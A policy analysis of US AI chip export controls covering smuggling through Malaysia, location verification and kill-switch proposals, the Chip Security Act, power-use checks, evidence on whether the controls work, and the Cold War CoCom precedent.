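The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed mandatory tracking in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports it, says that when he spoke to Nvidia's representatives in private, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which takes his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia didn't comment. But eight months after the association's statement, Nvidia decided to require its own software, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for its newer chips.

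Security is a more serious concern. Any new software that communicates with the outside world gives hackers something to attack, and a flaw could affect every data center that uses it. Nvidia replies that its software can only read information and can't change a chip's settings. It has also published the code for the part that customers install, so they can inspect it.

Customers may also worry about privacy, since a competitor could use data on how hard a customer's chips are working to infer when that customer is training a large model. A timed test needs only the identity of the chip that answered and how long the answer took, so a government could require a location test without requiring all the data that Fleet Intelligence collects.

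Foreign buyers also have to trust that an American company will not use the system against them. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing calls in Congress for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. If tracking makes buyers in friendly countries equally suspicious, some may buy non-American chips, although few of those match Nvidia's best.

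Supporters reply that honest buyers could benefit. Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), the original version of the bill now before Congress, argued that better tracking could let the United States relax its controls and send larger shipments to partner countries. For example, BIS might approve a Malaysian data center's application more quickly if it could confirm every week that the chips were still there, though the bill would not require faster approval.

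### Why switching off chips is different

A location test gives officials information without affecting how the chip works. Some proposals go further. Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area, and a kill switch would let someone disable it remotely.

The ability to disable smuggled chips remotely would give the United States much more power over them than tracking alone. Tracking might show that a server had gone to China and which company had bought it first, but American officials still couldn't get it back. If they could disable the server, it would be worth little to the buyer, and Chinese dealers would have trouble selling others like it.

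Geofencing is risky because it could disable chips by mistake or be misused. A false location reading could stop a lawful business from operating, whereas in a location test it leads to an inspection. A hacker who gained control of the feature could shut down data centers that hospitals and banks rely on. Foreign governments would also have to consider whether Washington might use it as a threat in a trade dispute.

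### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Its supporters cited the Supermicro indictment that month and an earlier congressional report. That report concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its AI model, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

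In June the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sets these deadlines for the Commerce Secretary, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

- After 210 days, report to Congress on which checks to require.
- After 270 days, publish proposed rules.
- After one year, require a way to verify whether data-center AI chips sent abroad have been illegally diverted.

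The check could be a timed location test, regular on-site audits, or statements from a reliable company confirming that the chips are all accounted for. That company would usually be an American one that keeps control of the chips. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already in a Malaysian data center wouldn't need a new check until one of those things happened.

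The amendment doesn't direct the Secretary to require kill switches, geofencing or physical changes to the chip, but it doesn't ban them either, and it leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers in place. The Secretary could waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, after showing that other powers could not solve the problem. Congress would get 30 days' notice.

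Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), an essay by a writer who claims no legal expertise, criticizes the version of the bill that the committee passed. That version requires "periodic" audits instead of unannounced ones, so a company might have time to hide a problem before inspectors arrive. Rehman also objects that the main deadline grew from 180 days to a year, and that stronger safeguards might not become mandatory for about four years.

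The June amendment gives Commerce even more freedom than the committee's version did. The committee wanted the checks to work "to the maximum extent practicable", while the amendment ties them to whatever the Secretary recommends. The committee also required companies to tell BIS when a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. The amendment lets Commerce decide whether to require such reports.

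The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would take BIS the equivalent of ten full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. The estimate counts only work such as writing rules, processing applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports, so it seems low if BIS is also supposed to follow up on thousands of chips that don't report their location.

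Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reports that by December 4, 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the bill in the final defense bill with few changes. Both chambers still had to pass the defense bill, as they have done every year for decades, and the president had to sign it. If it became law that month, Commerce would have until December 2027 to put the first requirements into effect.

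### Malaysia's disclosure plan and what electricity shows

Malaysia's planned disclosure rules for data centers would give its government its own figures on chip imports. If Malaysia shared them with BIS, officials could compare them with American export records. For example, if American companies reported sending 50,000 chips to Malaysia in a year and data centers there reported receiving 30,000, the governments would know to ask what happened to the other 20,000.

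A data center could lie about its imports, but electricity use is harder to fake because the power company has its own meter. A server with eight H100s uses about 10 kilowatts when it is busy, and cooling and other equipment might add another 3. For 10,000 H100s, that comes to

10,000 ÷ 8 × 13 kilowatts = about 16 megawatts.

If a data center claims to have 10,000 H100s but never uses more than 6 megawatts, it can't be running more than about 3,700 of them at full power. The others might be idle and drawing much less power, but few companies would spend $300 million on chips and leave most of them unused for months. Dummy servers like those in the Supermicro case would use no power.

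Megaspeed shows how this might work. Tom's Hardware reports that a Malaysian landlord ended Megaspeed's contract and gave its 68.4 megawatts of capacity to others. By the same calculation, that was enough for about 42,000 H100s. Megaspeed would have needed roughly 150 megawatts elsewhere to run the rest of the 136,000 chips it had imported, and more if many were newer models that use more power. Megaspeed had other sites, so this doesn't prove that chips were missing, but an inspector could have asked the company where it was getting the rest of its electricity.

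High power use is weaker evidence than low power use, because older servers or cryptocurrency miners can use just as much. A meter also can't show who is renting the chips. A data center in Johor uses as much electricity for a customer in Shanghai as for one in Kuala Lumpur, so officials still depend on the operator to screen its customers.

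## Are chips easier to police than currency, and does leakage defeat the purpose?

AI chips are easier to police than currency at the first sale, because few companies make them and servers are bulky. They are harder to police once they are abroad, because American officials can't arrest a chip dealer in Shenzhen, whereas a government with exchange controls could arrest people who traded dollars on its own streets.

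| | Foreign currency | AI chips | Rented computing | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original suppliers | Exporters, tourists and people working abroad | A few designers and mostly one foundry | Data center operators in many countries | A few leading developers |
| Ease of hiding | Cash fits in an envelope, and a false invoice needs no cash | A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, but its box can carry a false label | Nothing crosses a border, and an intermediary can hide the user | An encrypted copy looks like any other data |
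| Tracing one unit | Hard for cash, easier for bank transfers | Serial numbers, and secret keys in recent Nvidia chips, but no register of owners | The operator's records show each account's use | Copies are identical |
| Loss of value with age | Slow, unless inflation is high | Large within a few years | Unused time is lost at once | Large once a free model catches up |
| Power and maintenance | None | Constant | The operator provides both | None for storage, but many chips for heavy use |
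| Legality of resale at the destination | Usually illegal | Legal in China | Depends on the host country | Usually legal for published weights, illegal for stolen ones |

### What carries over from currency

Black markets in chips and currency both depend on false documents for deals that otherwise look real, so officials have to judge paperwork written by people who want the deal to go through.

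Investigators can also compare two countries' trade records, as Bhagwati did for Turkey. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China. Most of this gap could arise without any lying. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it shipped the server, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

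The prices are better evidence, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than an ordinary server costs. Nanos and colleagues, who work for a firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimate the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia, though neither figure proves what was inside a particular server.

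### What doesn't carry over

A high premium worsened the dollar shortage, but it can help chip controls. If a server costs three times as much in Shenzhen as it did a year ago, a Chinese company gets fewer servers for its money, which is roughly what the United States wants.

The United States also can't use the remedy that worked in Ghana and Nigeria, where the premium fell after their governments let the official price of a dollar rise. BIS could remove the premium on chips only by letting Chinese companies buy as many as they want.

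Delays in enforcement matter less for chips than for currency. A saver can buy dollars once and keep them for decades, but a company that relies on smuggled chips needs new ones every few years, so even a slow investigation can disrupt its next purchase.

Rented computing has no close equivalent in currency. A data center can cut off a customer at once, but a smuggled server is hard to recover. The Carnegie Endowment suggested before the November rule that Washington might have left this route open deliberately. Renting let American officials see what Chinese companies were doing, brought in business for American firms and gave the United States the option of threatening to cut off access.

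### How much leakage is too much?

American officials have not settled on a goal for the controls. The Institute for Security and Technology asks whether they want to cap China's AI capability, slow its growth or only influence how it develops. The amount of leakage they can tolerate depends on which goal they choose.

If the goal is to keep chips away from particular users, even a tiny leak can defeat it. C4ADS found a tender for two A800 chips and ten gaming cards from Shanghai Maritime University, which has supplied a design institute owned by a state defense manufacturer. Minzu University of China awarded a contract for a facial recognition server. Enforcement could hardly stop every purchase of that size.

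If the goal is to limit China's total computing power, officials can tolerate much more leakage, but they have to measure it against China's total rather than the world's. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and about a third of China's.

### The case that the controls work

Chris McGuire, the former official who criticized the H200 approvals, thinks the controls have worked because China can't make enough good chips to replace the ones it can't buy. David Feith, in a publication from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, also points to China's weak production. Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, argues that American companies lead partly because of privileged access to chips.

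Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 support them:

| Company | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Average per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 0.59 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 23 million | 3.9 |

Huawei makes about one chip for every four of Nvidia's but supplies less than 4 percent as much computing power. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written after the H200 decision of December 2025, McGuire predicted that this figure would be 4 percent even if Huawei made two million chips.

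Huawei's main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to a processor. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has started producing a version that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Epoch expects Huawei to use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory in about 510,000 of its 1.5 million chips this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

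A rough calculation suggests that the controls have reduced the total despite the smuggling. McGuire says that before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China. If Chinese buyers took 20 percent of Nvidia's computing power this year, they would get

0.20 × 23 million = 4.6 million H100-equivalents.

That is more than the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April as the total AI computing Chinese companies owned or rented, though its range went up to 4.8 million. But Chinese companies might not have kept their old share, because American companies have increased their spending so quickly.

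The November rule on rented computing should make the shortage worse. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the Beijing developer Zhipu may delay its next model from November to early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its computing abroad. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data center plans, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

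ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* models how long the rule would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of computing power. Each 10 percent of their rented computing that the rule stops would add slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. At that rate, the United States would have to stop more than half of the rented computing to gain six months.

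Estimates of how much of their total computing Chinese companies rent vary widely. This one puts the share at 20 percent. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at nearly 25 percent, and Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, at about 30 percent. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, published within days of the rule, gave 40 percent.

### What a shortage of chips can't prove

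China can be far behind in chips without being as far behind in models. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says the United States has about 16 times China's computing power, but the best Chinese models trail American ones by only about six and a half months. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that limited computing was one reason Chinese developers had concentrated on efficiency. They can also learn from American models through distillation. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could grow to nine months, so even a severe shortage might add only a few months.

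The controls aren't the only possible cause of the shortage either. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they couldn't match American spending on chips even if the United States allowed every sale. China's government has also kept out many of the H200s that BIS approved. McGuire called China's earlier refusal of American chips "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", but that looks less likely now that China has kept its limits for about a year after the United States offered better chips.

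### The case that the controls backfire

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says American policy has forced his company to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei. He argues that Chinese companies would otherwise keep buying American chips, leaving Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers. Huang also has an obvious financial interest. The Effective Altruism Forum essay on the economics of chip controls adds that the profits go to smugglers.

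Market figures from the research firm IDC, reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026), seem to support Huang:

| First half of 2026 | AI chips shipped in China | Change from a year earlier | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | Down 44% | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | Up from just over 300,000 | 28% |
| All companies | 2,008,000 | – | 100% |

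Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). The bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, compared with 40 percent last year.

DeepSeek has reportedly been training its next flagship model on Huawei chips. If that works, other developers may do the same. However, Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that the top Chinese labs still rely on Nvidia for their most intensive training.

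### What market share can't prove

IDC counts chips without adjusting for their computing power. At Epoch's average of 0.59 H100-equivalents per chip, the 572,000 chips that Huawei shipped come to about 340,000 H100-equivalents, which Nvidia produces in less than six days. IDC also didn't specify which Nvidia chips it counted or whether they included smuggled ones.

UBS and Epoch don't contradict each other. Chinese chipmakers' share of the market can rise because the market shrinks. If Chinese companies bought 1 million H100-equivalents a year and 900,000 came from Chinese chipmakers, UBS's forecast would be right and China could still be severely short of chips.

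The effect of American controls is also hard to separate from that of Chinese policy. China was trying to build its own chip industry before 2022, and it has reportedly made some companies buy Chinese chips as a condition for importing foreign ones. But the controls probably help Chinese chipmakers find customers. Zhang Yi, founder of the Chinese research firm iiMedia, says in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that the latest restrictions could act as "an accelerator" for Chinese chips. More customers bring money and experience, but they don't immediately give Huawei the memory and machinery it lacks.

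### How the balance might change by 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. In the first, Chinese companies can rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the second, the United States withdraws the H200 licenses and strictly enforces its rules on smuggling and renting.

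| Policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent through American companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the policy has no effect on Chinese chipmaking, strict enforcement gives the United States a larger advantage in every case. But if Huang is right that strict enforcement is what makes Chinese chipmaking grow quickly, the advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and the United States would have gained only a temporary lead.

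A temporary lead could still be valuable. Anthropic and others who favor strict controls think AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors, so the next few years could matter more than 2030. Huang expects a more gradual process, in which keeping Chinese customers dependent on American chips is worth more. They disagree about how fast AI will progress, which evidence about smuggling can't settle.

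### CoCom and the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

During the Cold War, the United States relied on its allies to help enforce its export controls. CoCom, the committee that coordinated these controls, started work in 1950 and eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Its members kept common lists of restricted goods, and any member could veto an exception. But CoCom had no treaty or police, so each government enforced the rules itself.

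CoCom's export controls kept the Soviet Union from openly buying the best Western computers and machine tools, and Soviet computers fell years behind. Documents that a KGB officer gave to French intelligence in 1981 and 1982 revealed a large Soviet program for stealing or secretly buying Western technology. The controls leaked, but they forced the Soviet Union to spend time and money getting around them. We can't tell how much of the Soviet lag they caused, because central planning also held back the computer industry.

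The best-known violation involved companies in two member countries. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The export papers described simpler machines that the rules allowed.

An employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom about it in late 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial, and acted only in 1987, after the United States pressed them with evidence. A Japanese court gave two managers suspended sentences and fined the company 2 million yen, or about $16,000, for sales worth around $17 million. The United States then banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years, and Japan lengthened its maximum prison sentence for such offenses.

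American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. Norwegian investigators found that companies in other member countries had made similar sales.

CoCom also had trouble when its members' interests differed. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, but their governments told them to honor their contracts. The United States gave up within months. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet threat had gone, and the agreement that replaced it gave members no veto over each other's exports.

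The United States needs less help from allies to control AI chips than to control the machines that make them, because no ally makes a close substitute for Nvidia's best chips without American technology. The Netherlands and Japan have important manufacturers of chipmaking machines, and both countries introduced their own restrictions in 2023. Epoch thinks limits on this equipment will keep China's leading foundry from making much denser chips until at least the end of the decade. That may be a more important result of allied cooperation than anything officials do about smuggled servers.

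### Changes that might reduce leakage

BIS could spend more time on each application if fewer goods needed a license. In 1991 CoCom cut its main list of industrial goods roughly in half, but it closed too soon afterward to show whether members enforced the shorter list better. Exempting slower AI chips would save BIS little work, because it expected its January and November 2026 rules each to add about 100 applications a year, and it processes about 30,500 in total. Dropping the license requirement for other goods would save more.

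The drawback is that buyers can combine weaker chips. Huawei already links 384 of its own chips into a single system. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a compromise for rented computing, with strict customer checks for the newest chips and easier access to older ones.

**Fast approval for trusted buyers.** The November rule exempts American companies in countries such as Malaysia, so officials can concentrate on less familiar buyers. But officials can't tell from a buyer's nationality who will use the chips. Oracle, an American company, reportedly planned to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years but canceled in early November after US officials raised concerns. The exemption also puts honest Malaysian competitors at a disadvantage, because they have to wait for approval.

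Auctioning licenses or charging a set price for them would reduce smuggling only if enough buyers could get one. Suppose a smuggled chip costs $50,000 and a legal one costs $30,000 plus a $15,000 license charge. A buyer who can get a license saves $5,000 by buying legally. There is some evidence that legal supply reduces smuggling, since demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted its restriction on the H20.

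The drawback is that China gets more computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology cites an estimate that the January rule would let Chinese buyers purchase nearly 1 million H200s, more than twice as many comparable chips as Chinese factories were expected to make this year.

Stricter checks at the first sale let a supplier refuse a suspicious order before any chip leaves, as one did with the $170 million order. The November rule seems to have made companies more careful. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro have told customers in Southeast Asia that they can't ship servers already on order. Banks also paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would have served ByteDance. Some of the buyers who can't get their servers are probably honest.

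Checks on rented computing also reduce customers' privacy. If a customer can split a job among ten data centers, BIS may have to lower its threshold tenfold to catch it. Providers would then have to compare payment details and usage patterns across many accounts, most of which belong to researchers and ordinary businesses.

Joint enforcement with transit states could cover a large part of the trade with inspections at a few places in Malaysia. Three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the computing power that Epoch tracks at foreign sites linked to Chinese tenants, according to ChinaTalk. Singapore and the United States have already inspected Megaspeed together.

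But Malaysia earns money from these data centers and doesn't share America's rivalry with China, so it has less reason to cooperate than CoCom's members had. The United States could offer faster licenses in return for cooperation, but that would increase the damage if Malaysian inspectors missed a smuggler. Chinese companies might also move elsewhere. Guo Shan of Hutong Research suggests intermediaries could rent computing for them in Japan or Kazakhstan.
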